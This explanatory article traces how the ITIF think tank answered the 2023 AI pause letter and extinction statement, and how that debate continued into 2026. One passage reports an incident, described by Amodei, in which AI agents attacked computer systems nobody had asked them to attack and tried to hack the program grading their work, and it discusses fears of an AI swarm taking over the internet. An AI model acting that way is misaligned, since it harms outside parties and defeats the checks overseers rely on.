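# How the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation answered the 2023 AI pause letter and extinction statement

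## The two warnings of 2023 and the think tank that rejected them

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a technology policy think tank in Washington, D.C., that usually argues for faster innovation and lighter regulation. In 2023 analysts at ITIF and its Center for Data Innovation rejected two public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months (the pause letter). On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a single sentence that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (the extinction statement).

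Both warnings concern, at least in part, existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. ITIF analyst Hodan Omaar (2023) used the term in the same sense in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, defining existential harms as those that would "annihilate humanity or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The two sides disagreed about how likely such harms are and what to do about them.

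### The pause letter

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language, and it can also take images as input. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, the company first trained the model to predict the next word in public and licensed text. It then adjusted the model's behaviour by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that rewards a model for the kind of answer people prefer. GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still sometimes made up facts and reasoned badly, and that users could still get round its safeguards.

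That release and the date on the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), are eight days apart. The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The staff had planned a longer embargo, but copies reached social media early, and pranksters added the names of people who had never signed. The institute admitted this in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), two days after the letter became news. By 29 March, when Kahn (2023) covered the letter in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100*, the list had passed 1,100 names.

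The letter's central demand was that all AI laboratories immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. General research could continue, and companies could keep selling their existing systems. The institute said the request affected only the very few developers able to train anything larger.

The letter does not define "more powerful". The institute later suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in, so that a pause might cover every run above some threshold, but it did not give a figure. The letter is even vaguer about verification. It calls for a pause that is "public and verifiable" and includes "all key actors", but it does not name anyone to verify it. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which should make any system that follows them "safe beyond a reasonable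 doubt". Independent outside experts would audit and oversee these protocols, not the pause itself. If the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium". The letter does not specify which governments, under what law or for how long.

A longer programme stands beside the pause. The signers wanted

- new regulators dedicated to AI;
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
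- watermarks, to help people tell real material from synthetic;
- auditing and certification;
- liability for harm that AI causes;
- public money for safety research;
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption.

The institute conceded that all this would take longer than six months. It hoped that companies racing one another would use the break to coordinate, and that the call for a pause would build political will for the rest.

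The letter gives its reasons as a series of questions. Two of them are whether people should let machines flood their information channels with propaganda and whether they should automate away all the jobs, "including the fulfilling ones". These would matter even to a reader who thought extinction absurd. The others are whether people should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us" and whether they should risk losing control of civilisation. Only these last two are plainly about existential risk.

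The signers also cited OpenAI's own statement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced developers to limit how fast they increased computing power. The signers replied, "That point is now." The institute defines AGI a little more strictly, as systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task".

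The letter cites twelve works to support its claim that AI can pose "profound risks to society and humanity". Several are standard texts on existential risk: Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, about AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields; Russell's *Human Compatible*; and Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* Others deal with more immediate issues, such as the effect of language models on the labour market. The letter cites press reports of remarks by Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis, head of DeepMind, to show that the laboratories acknowledged the risks.

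Within days, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reported complaints from four of the researchers cited in the pause letter. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known critique of large language models, thought the letter took questionable ideas for granted and ignored harms already happening. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose cited paper is about present-day AI making other existential threats worse, objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence to exacerbate those risks". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that a citation claims support for one sentence and does not imply that the researcher endorses the whole letter. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and another of those cited, stood by the letter's contents.

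The *Stochastic Parrots* counter-letter then accused the institute of "fearmongering and AI hype". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, compared the two letters and found a good deal of common ground. Both called for more regulation and tools such as watermarking, and both expressed concern about competition between companies and countries. ITIF was therefore not alone in calling the pause letter's fears inflated, but it drew a very different conclusion from critics who wanted governments to act on present harms.

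One of the letter's footnotes drew separate criticism. The letter states that society has paused other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects, and the footnote lists as examples human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make pathogens more dangerous) and eugenics. In its later answers, the institute cited a milder precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

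Signatures kept arriving for months. A copy the Future of Life Institute made on 5 May 2023 shows 27,565, and the count on its site has since reached 31,810. Prominent signers include Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Elon Musk; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; the physicist John Hopfield; the economist Daron Acemoglu; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A few researchers at DeepMind signed, but the institute's list of prominent signers doesn't include the chief executive of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Musk's signature led some to suspect that he wanted to hold back competitors. The Musk Foundation was a major donor to the institute, though Tegmark told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter.

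### The extinction statement

Two months later, the chief executives of those three companies did sign a one-line statement, which Meyer (2023) quotes in full in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*. The signers said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" deserved the same priority worldwide as dangers to the whole of society like nuclear war and pandemics. They gave no probability or date for extinction and didn't explain how it would happen.

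The Center for AI Safety deliberately kept its *Statement on AI Risk* short. The organisers explain that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". They also wanted to make it common knowledge how many experts took those risks seriously. A long document with a list of policies would have served this purpose badly, since each added clause could give possible signers another reason not to sign.

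In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) reported on 30 May that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) leads with Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio, both Turing Award winners and the two most cited computer scientists, and with Altman and Hassabis. Other signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Ilya Sutskever, a scientist behind every version of GPT up to then, and Russell and his textbook co-author Peter Norvig. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed, but leaders from Meta did not. The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact and so avoided the Future of Life Institute's trouble with false names. Bengio, Russell and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, signed both the statement and the pause letter.

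In the press release, Hendrycks, who ran the organisation behind the one-sentence statement, called for guardrails, new institutions and "global action". He said the effort should match the cooperation that has reduced the risk of nuclear war. He also wanted governments to deal with malicious use and misinformation in the meantime. The signers, however, had endorsed only the statement itself.

The extinction statement did not ask for a pause, so Altman, Hassabis and Amodei could sign it without contradiction while running companies that competed to build the strongest models. The two documents therefore need different answers. If a six-month pause would be costly, or if rivals abroad would ignore it, that counts against the pause letter but not against the extinction statement. To answer the statement, a critic has to argue that the danger is too unlikely, too remote or too poorly evidenced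 to rank with pandemics and nuclear war. That argument, if it works, also weakens the pause letter, but it doesn't address the letter's worries about propaganda and jobs. Someone who accepts the extinction statement in full still needs a further argument to conclude that a pause would help.

### ITIF and the Center for Data Innovation

The economist Robert D. Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006 as a non-profit, nonpartisan institute. Its stated mission is to develop and promote policies that speed up innovation and raise productivity. The Center for Data Innovation, one of ITIF's several policy centres, does the same for data and AI, and promotes what ITIF describes as the "tremendous economic and social benefits" of data-driven innovation.

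ITIF states in its published principles that innovation is "almost always a force for good" and that policy should "almost always err on the side of spurring innovation". It wants regulators to hinder innovation as little as reasonable public goals allow, and to judge each technology by objective criteria rather than "the passions of the day". It also thinks government should actively promote technology while mostly avoiding restrictions on it. ITIF supports public spending on research and skills, backs a national industrial strategy, and counts among its successes parts of the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds the American semiconductor industry. Someone with these principles will respond to a proposed halt to AI training by first asking what would be lost.

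Journalists covering the pause debate called ITIF "industry-funded", including in two articles that ITIF excerpted on its own site, *AI’s Great “Pause” Debate* (2023) and *Congress Is Falling Behind on AI* (2023). ITIF's *Our Supporters* supports that description. It names everyone who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, most of them companies or trade associations. The list includes Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and SpaceX, as well as drug makers, telecoms firms and a handful of family and charitable foundations. It dates from 2026 and gives no individual amounts, so it doesn't show who funded ITIF's work in 2023 or how much any one donor matters.

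ITIF says it keeps its editorial independence. Several of the listed companies would lose from a halt to frontier training, which is a fair reason to check ITIF's arguments carefully. Still, the donors' interests do not fully match its positions. Amodei and Hassabis signed the extinction statement that ITIF later dismissed, and Musk, who runs SpaceX, signed the pause letter.

### The authors and their replies

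Daniel Castro wrote or co-wrote most of the replies. He joined ITIF in 2007 and in 2023 was a vice president there and director of the Center for Data Innovation. ITIF (2026) announced that he had succeeded Atkinson as president on 4 May 2026. Patrick Grady was a policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation who worked on AI and content moderation. David Moschella, a non-resident senior fellow at ITIF, writes its "Defending Digital" series against popular criticisms of the technology industry. He previously ran worldwide research at IDC, a market analysis firm. Omaar was a senior policy analyst at ITIF at the time of the Senate forum.

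Their main replies are listed below. Any dated before 30 May 2023, when the extinction statement was published, cannot be an answer to it.

- **29 March 2023.** Castro, in *The Sky Is Not Falling*, rejects the pause letter on the day it makes the news, largely on grounds of opportunity cost, the benefits lost when a technology arrives later than it could have.
- **1 May 2023.** Grady and Castro (2023), in *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, fit the fear of AI into a four-stage "tech panic cycle" and apply the word "doomer", a usually disparaging name for someone who thinks AI may well destroy humanity.
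- **16 May 2023.** Castro, in an interview with the press, urges Congress to take a hands-off approach to AI.
- **15 June 2023.** Moschella takes the extinction statement apart phrase by phrase in ITIF's *There’s Little Evidence for Today’s AI Alarmism* (2023).
- **6 December 2023.** Omaar, in the statement to the Senate forum, criticises talk of "God-like AI" and proposes an institute to watch for the arrival of AGI.
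- **September 2026.** Castro, by now president of ITIF, opposes the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar.

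## Daniel Castro's case against pausing AI development

In a statement on 29 March 2023, Castro dismissed the idea that large language models threaten humanity's existence. He argued that a pause would give China an advantage and delay better health care, safer workplaces and safer transport. He wrote that for most people the risk is that AI "is not deployed soon enough".

Days later, Castro gave his reasons in *No to the AI Pause* (2023), published in Faster, Please!, a newsletter that favours rapid technological progress. He argued that China would carry on whatever other countries did, that developers could work on the risks while they built the technology, and that slower development would delay the use of AI in fields such as health care and education. These are practical objections, and someone who takes extinction seriously could accept a good part of them. Castro gave no figures to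 support them.

### The complaint about cloning and eugenics

Castro opened the statement by saying that comparing language models such as GPT-4 to human cloning and eugenics was "both outrageous and unfounded". He repeated this criticism in the interview.

Cloning and eugenics appear only in the Future of Life Institute's footnote listing technologies that society has paused. The signers cited them as precedents for restraint and did not argue that GPT-4 resembles cloning in what it does or how wrong it is.

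Castro is still partly right. By calling these "other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects", the signers put giant AI models in the same class, which he denies they belong in. Eugenics is also a poor example. It was more a social programme than a technology, and governments practised it for decades before it fell into disgrace. Nobody paused it to make it safe. The institute's later example, the Asilomar conference, suits the letter much better because research resumed afterwards.

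In the interview, Castro also explained the signers' reasoning as he understood it. Earlier language models had shown emergent abilities, such as arithmetic, that their creators had not predicted, so later models might show dangerous ones that nobody could control. He answered that AI is "neither alive nor magic", and that steady progress in computing is very different from computers becoming self-aware. But the signers never mentioned self-awareness, and their worry doesn't depend on it, because a program doesn't need to be aware of anything to have a dangerous ability that its makers did not plan.

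### Whether a pause would help China

"Under no scenario is China going to stop", Castro told the newsletter, so countries "unilaterally halting" their own work would only put themselves at a disadvantage. But the signers asked for a pause that included every key actor and that outsiders could verify. If such a pause had held, Chinese laboratories would have stopped too, and no country would have gained an advantage.

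Castro's argument against that proposal is a prediction that the agreement would never come about. This was reasonable, since the signers wanted the pause immediately and named no one to verify it. His objection would have applied in full if the U.S. government alone had imposed the moratorium the signers wanted as a fallback.

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) argues that six months is too short for others to catch up, and that nobody "wins" by developing a system they may be unable to control. It doesn't give figures for how much ground a one-sided six-month pause would lose, either. Evidence from 2026 provides some, though for a later stage of the race.

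The gap in computing power is wide. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimated how much power it could use from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, and which chips it held from Huawei's sales. They put its computing power at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much, and Cottier and Bye expect the Huawei site to stay far behind until at least 2028. Also for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

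A single site does not represent a whole country's computing power, however, and Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report relaying the *South China Morning Post*, puts the rented amount at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is close to the capacity of Colossus 2. The gap also depends on American export controls. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more AI computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

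The American lead looks much smaller in the models themselves. In a November 2026 passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On that estimate, a one-sided pause of six months could use up half the lead or all of it. It seems less likely to put China well ahead. A follower can save effort by learning from what the leader has already shown to work, but to overtake the leader it has to do its own giant training runs, which China's shortage of chips would hinder. Castro's argument would be stronger against a longer one-sided pause.

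Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, starts from the same short lead but reaches nearly the opposite policy. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead, so it probably needs a deal with China. He would have the United States pause AI research first, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and resume as slowly as it safely could if the talks failed. Castro treats China's refusal as certain, but so far there is little evidence either way. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but a hotline falls far short of both countries halting their largest training runs.

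Castro has also used the argument from rivalry against a much milder measure than a pause. In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026), he opposed requiring government approval before a company releases a model, arguing that foreign developers would carry on and anyone could still download the open-weight models they published. If rivalry counts against an approval rule as well as a pause, it counts against almost any binding rule that slows American companies down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes secure by dropping safety oversight in order to win, and argues that national security needs stronger regulation. The label fits Castro only in part, because his 2026 article also asked Congress for more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,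 the federal body that tests frontier models. He favours testing in partnership with companies but opposes making them ask permission.

### Whether safety work can keep up

Castro saw "no reason" why work on AI's risks could not proceed in parallel with development, and thought the two should go "hand-in-hand". It is surely possible to do both at once. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation.

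The claim does not account for speed. If safety researchers need two years to learn how to control a certain kind of system and developers need one year to build it, the safety work will finish a year late even if both groups start at the same time. The signers wanted confidence in a system's safety before anyone built it, and in 2023 Castro did not explain why parallel work would finish in time.

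Castro came closer to an answer on 16 September 2026, in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*. He argued that more capable AI could give researchers better tools for finding software flaws, for automated red-teaming (attacking a system to expose its weaknesses) and for interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). In his view, holding AI back might limit some risks but could also limit the tools for managing them.

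This argument improves on the 2023 version because it gives a reason why safety research might speed up along with capability. OpenAI likewise hopes to use each generation of AI to make the next one safer and easier to control, but it also wants governments to set shared safety thresholds for when development should slow or stop. Better tools help people build stronger systems as well as control them, and Castro offers no evidence about which effect is larger.

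Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He warns that, left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. He also points to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was slight, but Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He may be wrong about the timing, but the incident is evidence that safety work had not kept up even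 with the systems of that summer.

Amodei agrees with Castro about the 2023 pause, however. He writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment (whether they reliably pursue what people intend) would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Castro's point about tools rests on much the same premise, that researchers need capable models to make progress on safety. But Amodei thinks that in 2026, now that such models exist, an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough, even with AI speeding up the research.

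Amodei suggests a way to slow AI development while keeping much of what Castro wants from stronger models. During a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, but safety researchers could use it immediately. Based on his modelling, Lifland estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, with wide uncertainty around both figures.

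### What a delay would cost

Castro devoted more of his statement to opportunity cost than to anything else. His reasoning was that the harm from deploying a technology too early is easier to see than the harm from deploying it too late. A death caused by a self-driving car makes the news, but hardly anyone blames the delay when someone dies in an ordinary crash that a better car would have avoided. He told the newsletter that "hesitancy will have the upper hand" until policymakers also fear headlines about late deployment. The newsletter's author asked how the pandemic years would have gone if someone had paused research on mRNA vaccines in the late 2010s.

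Delaying AI would harm people it could have helped, and people who want to slow it down accept this too. Dario Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The dispute is over how much harm this particular pause would have done.

The harm from a six-month pause may be smaller than Castro implied. The signers left existing systems on the market, so a hospital could have kept using GPT-4 throughout. Castro said in the interview that health care, education and transport are among the slowest fields to change, partly because regulation moves more slowly than technology. If regulators and hospitals are what hold back adoption, a six-month delay in developing new models need not delay their use in patient care by as long. But a short pause may not stay short. The newsletter's author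 feared that the same better-safe-than-sorry thinking would one day lead to a permanent pause.

Some arithmetic helps to show what is at stake. The figures here are illustrative and are not ITIF's. Suppose that a six-month delay costs 100,000 lives, and that the catastrophe in question would kill all 8 billion people alive. The pause breaks even when the lives it can expect to save equal the lives it costs:

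8,000,000,000 × (reduction in the chance of catastrophe) = 100,000

The pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.00125 percentage points, or one chance in 80,000. Someone who puts that risk at 1% would need the pause to remove only an eight-hundredth of it. For someone who puts the whole risk below one in 80,000, no pause could reduce it enough to justify the delay. If the delay led to a million deaths, the required reduction would be one in 8,000. Counting future generations lowers the required reduction, and counting benefits other than lives saved, such as higher incomes, raises it.

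The calculation assumes that a pause would reduce the risk, so the low bar isn't enough to settle the matter in favour of pausing. If laboratories stop for six months, learn nothing useful and then carry on as before, the risk doesn't fall, and the loss of even one life to the delay is unjustified. If the pause lets a less careful developer take the lead, the risk rises, and the pause leads to deaths through both the delay and the added risk.

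Castro's other two arguments matter most here. A pause might increase the risk if he is right about China, and it would add little if he is right that safety work can keep pace anyway. The signers put their hopes in shared safety protocols and political will. Neither side estimated how much a pause would change the risk, and it is hard to see how anyone could have measured a change of one in 80,000.

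### From a pause to a ban on superintelligence

By late 2025 the demand had grown from a pause to a ban. A statement with more than 134,000 signatures, which the Future of Life Institute dates to September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. In December Castro argued against such bans in the magazine *The Dispatch*. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarises his argument that a ban would rest on speculation, halt scientific progress and weaken the US economy and security. He also argued that it would break with an American tradition of protecting "the freedom to think and innovate", an argument he had not used in 2023.

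The objection from delay is stronger against a prohibition with no end date than against the pause letter, because such a ban could last for decades. At the rate in the example above, a ten-year delay would lose 2 million lives, and the ban would have to cut the risk of extinction by one in 4,000 to save as many in expectation. But it would also allow far more time for safety research, so the possible benefit is larger too.

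Instead of a ban, Castro proposed monitoring incidents and auditing high-risk systems. The pause signers had also called for auditing, so the two sides are closer on oversight than their headlines suggest. Another claim in the summary, that today's systems are "powerful tools, not autonomous threats", is now hard to defend, because by the following September Amodei was describing agents that had attacked outside targets on their own initiative.

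Sanders and Casar's bill turned the demand into proposed law. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Their definition of superintelligence covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. That includes what most people would call AGI, which gives Castro some grounds for calling the ban "sweeping".

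In his reply for ITIF, Castro repeated all three arguments from 2023 and added that AI could lower costs for American families. He was more careful about China, writing that it will not stop "simply because the United States does", where he had once said it would stop "under no scenario". The new claim is easier to defend, and it is a stronger objection to this bill than to the pause letter, because an act of Congress can't bind a laboratory in Beijing. But he went too far in saying that a Chinese lead would do "nothing to eliminate the underlying risks", if he meant that an American halt would not affect those risks. American companies are ahead, so a halt by them would at least postpone the most capable systems.

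### The laboratory heads call for a slowdown

In September 2026, some of the people Castro had defended against a pause called for a slowdown themselves. Amodei published his essay, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported slowing down. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, reports that President Trump rejected the idea two days after the first calls, arguing that whoever wins with AI wins.

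Castro answered in his essay of 16 September that their expertise was worth considering but their position was "hardly new", since Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had all signed the extinction statement. He is right about their fear, but their remedy was new. The statement had not asked for a slowdown, and Amodei thinks a pause would have been pointless at the time.

Amodei also wants much less than a pause. His plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. In his second essay he still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable", because he says authoritarian states must not get there first and the benefits are great. Castro holds a similar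 view of a pause, but the two disagree about whether safety work will keep up if nobody slows AI development.

Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for one of its own models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights, the files that make up a trained model, and to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

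Lifland, however, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because the rest of Anthropic's research continued, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If useful capabilities are delayed about as little, Castro's objection about delay hardly applies. His worry about China may even count in favour of this delay, since a company gains little by training a model sooner if a rival can steal the weights.

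Outsiders have more trouble telling whether Anthropic really slowed down. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on their later training stages, as it might have done anyway. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who should be able to find out.

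## The "tech panic" report and its picture of "doomers"

A month after his statement on the pause letter, Castro and his colleague Patrick Grady published a longer reply to the fear of AI. Castro had argued that a pause would mean giving up too much. Now he and Grady tried to explain why people were afraid of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or music from a simple prompt. They thought the public was going through a "tech panic" much like earlier ones over books, records and films, and they advised lawmakers to wait until it was over.

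### The four stages

The tech panic cycle starts with "Trusting Beginnings", when only inventors, specialists and commentators know the technology. Fear is low, though a few "doomsayers" warn of hypothetical harms. "Rising Panic" begins once the press and public accept those warnings. Threatened industries join in, politicians repeat the claims in hearings and draft laws, and fear climbs to a "height of hysteria". In "Deflating Fears", people use the technology, like it and notice that the worst hasn't happened. By "Moving On", the technology is ordinary, people laugh at the old fears, and the alarmists worry about something newer.

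Castro had used the same stages eight years earlier in ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015), which he wrote with Alan McQuinn. The report borrows from the research firm Gartner's "hype cycle", in which marketing inflates hopes for a product before anyone puts it to practical use. It describes a matching cycle of fear, in which privacy advocates make outsized claims and the news media carry them to policymakers. Its cases run from the Kodak camera of 1888 to commercial drones, according to ITIF's *When Should We Hit the Panic Button on Privacy Concerns?* (2015). Castro and McQuinn thought such fears did real damage, and pointed out that seven in ten consumers said they would not use Google Glass, a wearable display, because of privacy concerns.

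*Privacy Panic Cycle*, a commentary published at the time on the Canadian legal site Slaw, replied that such panics are common but nobody can dismiss them all as baseless. The commentator suggested comparing each new technology's risks with those of existing technology. This takes more work than placing a fear on a curve, and it could give a different answer for each technology.

### Recorded sound, from Edison to the royalty deal

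Grady and Castro trace the cycle in three older technologies: printed books, recorded sound and motion pictures. Recorded sound is the clearest example of how the stages work.

Thomas Edison invented the phonograph in 1877. The following year *The New York Times* warned that people would no longer dare to speak freely at home, and suggested using "a hemp rope" on Edison. But early recordings were poor and posed little threat to live musicians, so the alarm stayed limited.

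The panic over recorded music began when recordings improved enough for artists to live off them. The composer John Philip Sousa complained that "mechanical music" would ruin singing as an accomplishment and discourage study. Sound films arrived in 1927 and jukeboxes a few years later, and the American Federation of Musicians, a union, asked federal regulators to limit the playing of records on the radio. Newspapers blamed jazz, which records had helped to spread, for suicide, murder and bodily ailments, and a physician at Heidelberg blamed the jazz age for tooth decay. Grady and Castro add that the alarm over records fuelled a racist panic about Black music.

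By 1942, recordings filled 55.9% of American radio stations' music airtime. The union banned its members from recording that year, but 73% of Americans in one poll wanted legal action against it. After a Senate hearing, the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro say the "Moving On" stage began then.

The jazz headlines are as silly as Grady and Castro suggest, but the musicians' fears had more basis. Thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films lost their work to the talkies, even if others later found new kinds of work. Grady and Castro still call the fear of job losses "clearly unfounded" because live music survived. They do concede that Sousa had a legitimate point about companies copying a composer's work without paying. Congress agreed, and in 1909 it gave composers a right to royalties on mechanical copies. If Congress had waited for the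 final stage of the cycle, composers would not have gotten that right until the 1940s.

### Where generative AI stood in May 2023

For generative AI, Grady and Castro start the cycle in 2014 with generative adversarial networks, which produce images by training two neural networks against each other. Deepfakes worried some people from 2017, but fear stayed low. They date the early panic to 2022, when an artist won a state fair prize with an AI-made picture. That year, a Google employee also claimed that a chatbot had become sentient. ChatGPT, released that November, reached 100 million users in two months. In March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT, and members of the European Parliament were drafting amendments to treat text generators as "high risk".

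Grady and Castro concluded that the panic over generative AI was in its second stage and had not yet peaked. They cited the pause letter as one sign of it and called the letter's more than 25,000 signers "alarmists". ITIF titled its press release *Panic Over Generative AI Is Nearing the "Height of Hysteria"*.

The report did catch some bad claims. The campaign group Access Now had accused Microsoft of training a voice generator by secretly listening to Teams users, but the training data came from a public audio archive. A *Vice* headline said GPT would affect 80% of American workers' jobs, but the underlying research had found that around 80% of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected.

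Their own checking was not always careful, though. The linguist Noam Chomsky had argued that chatbots would misread the sentence "John is too stubborn to talk to". Grady and Castro answered with a passage from ChatGPT that they thought proved him wrong, but their endnote shows that they had asked about "John is too stubborn", without the words "to talk to" that make the sentence difficult. They also claimed, without enough support, that ChatGPT had not learned the rules of chemistry and was "only parroting" what others had written.

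### "Antitech crusaders" and the case of Yudkowsky

Grady and Castro think four things drive every panic: elitism, threatened industries, the news media and "antitech crusaders", professional critics who need a danger to write about. They argue that many alarmists have "an incentive to find or exaggerate a reason for alarm" because alarm brings in money for their advocacy. Their examples of crusaders' work include *Weapons of Math Destruction* and *Algorithms of Oppression*, books about unfairness in algorithms already in use. The writers of these books have little in common with people who fear extinction, and often disagree with them about what matters.

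They call only one person an "AI doomer": Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has done as much as anyone to develop and spread the idea that advanced AI could kill everybody. They write that he predicted that "the Singularity", which they define as the end of humanity caused by superhuman machine intelligence, would happen by 2021. They add that he set up a nonprofit that received nearly $15 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, from 2016 through 2020. They cite Open Philanthropy's own list of grants for this figure.

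The report cites the philosopher David Chalmers for the prediction. His paper *The Singularity* (2010) does say that Yudkowsky predicted, in a 1996 article, a singularity by 2021. But Chalmers doesn't share the report's definition of the word. He uses it for an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. He thinks this could bring a cure for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or an end to the human race. He also notes in a footnote that Yudkowsky had marked the article "obsolete" and no longer endorsed the estimate in his later work.

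Yudkowsky's early writing is even further from what Grady and Castro describe. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) defined the Singularity as the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and wanted to bring it about by 2010, or preferably by 2005. He counted the destruction of all intelligent life as failure because it would permanently prevent the Singularity. He expected nanotechnology to wipe out humanity and wanted to build an AI quickly, before it could. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) also described ways humans might continue after the Singularity. In one, the superintelligences leave the universe and the human world stays as it was. In another, they upgrade people and keep copies of their old selves.

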